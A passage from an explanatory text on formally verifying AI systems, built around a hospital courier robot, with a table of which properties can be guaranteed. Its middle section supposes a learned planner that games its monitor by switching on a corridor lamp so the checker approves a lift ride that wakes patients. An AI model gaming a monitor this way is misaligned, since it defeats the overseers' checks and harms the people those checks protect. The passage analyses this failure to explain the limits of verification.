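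Later overviews treat the full proposal as a direction for research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design, but says the required world models are still "challenging to construct". It also lists the smaller step of turning part of what a network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. It notes that a physicist could usually program a rocket-steering method she had discovered, but not how she recognises her mother. By the same reasoning, engineers could probably move the courier's route planning into verified code, but not its ability to see whether someone is asleep. *SoK* (2026), an overview of formal methods for checking information, considers verifying a whole system that contains a language model impractical at present, and recommends checks during operation as a supplement.

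### Never wake the patients

Suppose the engineers store the courier's goal in a program and run every command through a checker that enforces the earlier rule about routine trips in the lift. As with the proofs by Dennis and colleagues, the guarantee covers the robot's decisions but not their external effects, so patients can still wake if the monitor is wrong.

The information must also be current. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the facts their rules refer to, but patients can fall asleep between the check and the ride, as in the earlier model-checking example.

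The network that proposes plans creates a less obvious risk. Suppose its training rewarded fast deliveries, and the monitor is a camera that reports "awake" whenever the corridor lamp is on. The planner may learn to switch on the lamp before it proposes the lift. The checker accepts the plan because no rule mentions the lamp, and the patients wake up. The planner can learn this without representing the lamp as a way of deceiving anyone, provided that plans containing this step earned more reward. The monitor's measured error rate of 1 per cent no longer applies, because it was measured on ordinary nights and the planner now creates the situations in which the monitor fails.

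Keeping the goal outside the learned parameters does help with the green door, if the program can recognise ward 3 without the trained camera network. The hospital could put a radio tag in the ward and let the robot release the medicine only when it detects the tag. A robot that drove to a green door at the laundry would keep the medicine in its tray. The delivery would still fail, but the engineers would find out at once.

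| Statement about the courier | Is it guaranteed? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Its stored goal is "the medicine is in ward 3" | yes | nothing learned, since an engineer can read the goal |
| It never enters the lift on a routine delivery while its current record shows sleeping patients | yes, by proof | every command going through the checker |
| It hands over the medicine only in ward 3 | yes, if the tag works | the tag, or the camera network if there is no tag |
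| It never wakes patients on a routine delivery | no, at best with a known probability | the monitor, in the situations that the planner brings about |
| It delivers whenever the rules allow | no | the planner's ability |
| Its plans serve only the stated goal | no | what the planner learned to pursue |

The last row is the linking problem again, now for a network with a narrower job. The engineers can reduce the danger by accepting only plans from a short list they have checked. The planner then can't use the lamp, but it also can't find a new route when the lift breaks down, which is the kind of problem they trained a network to solve.
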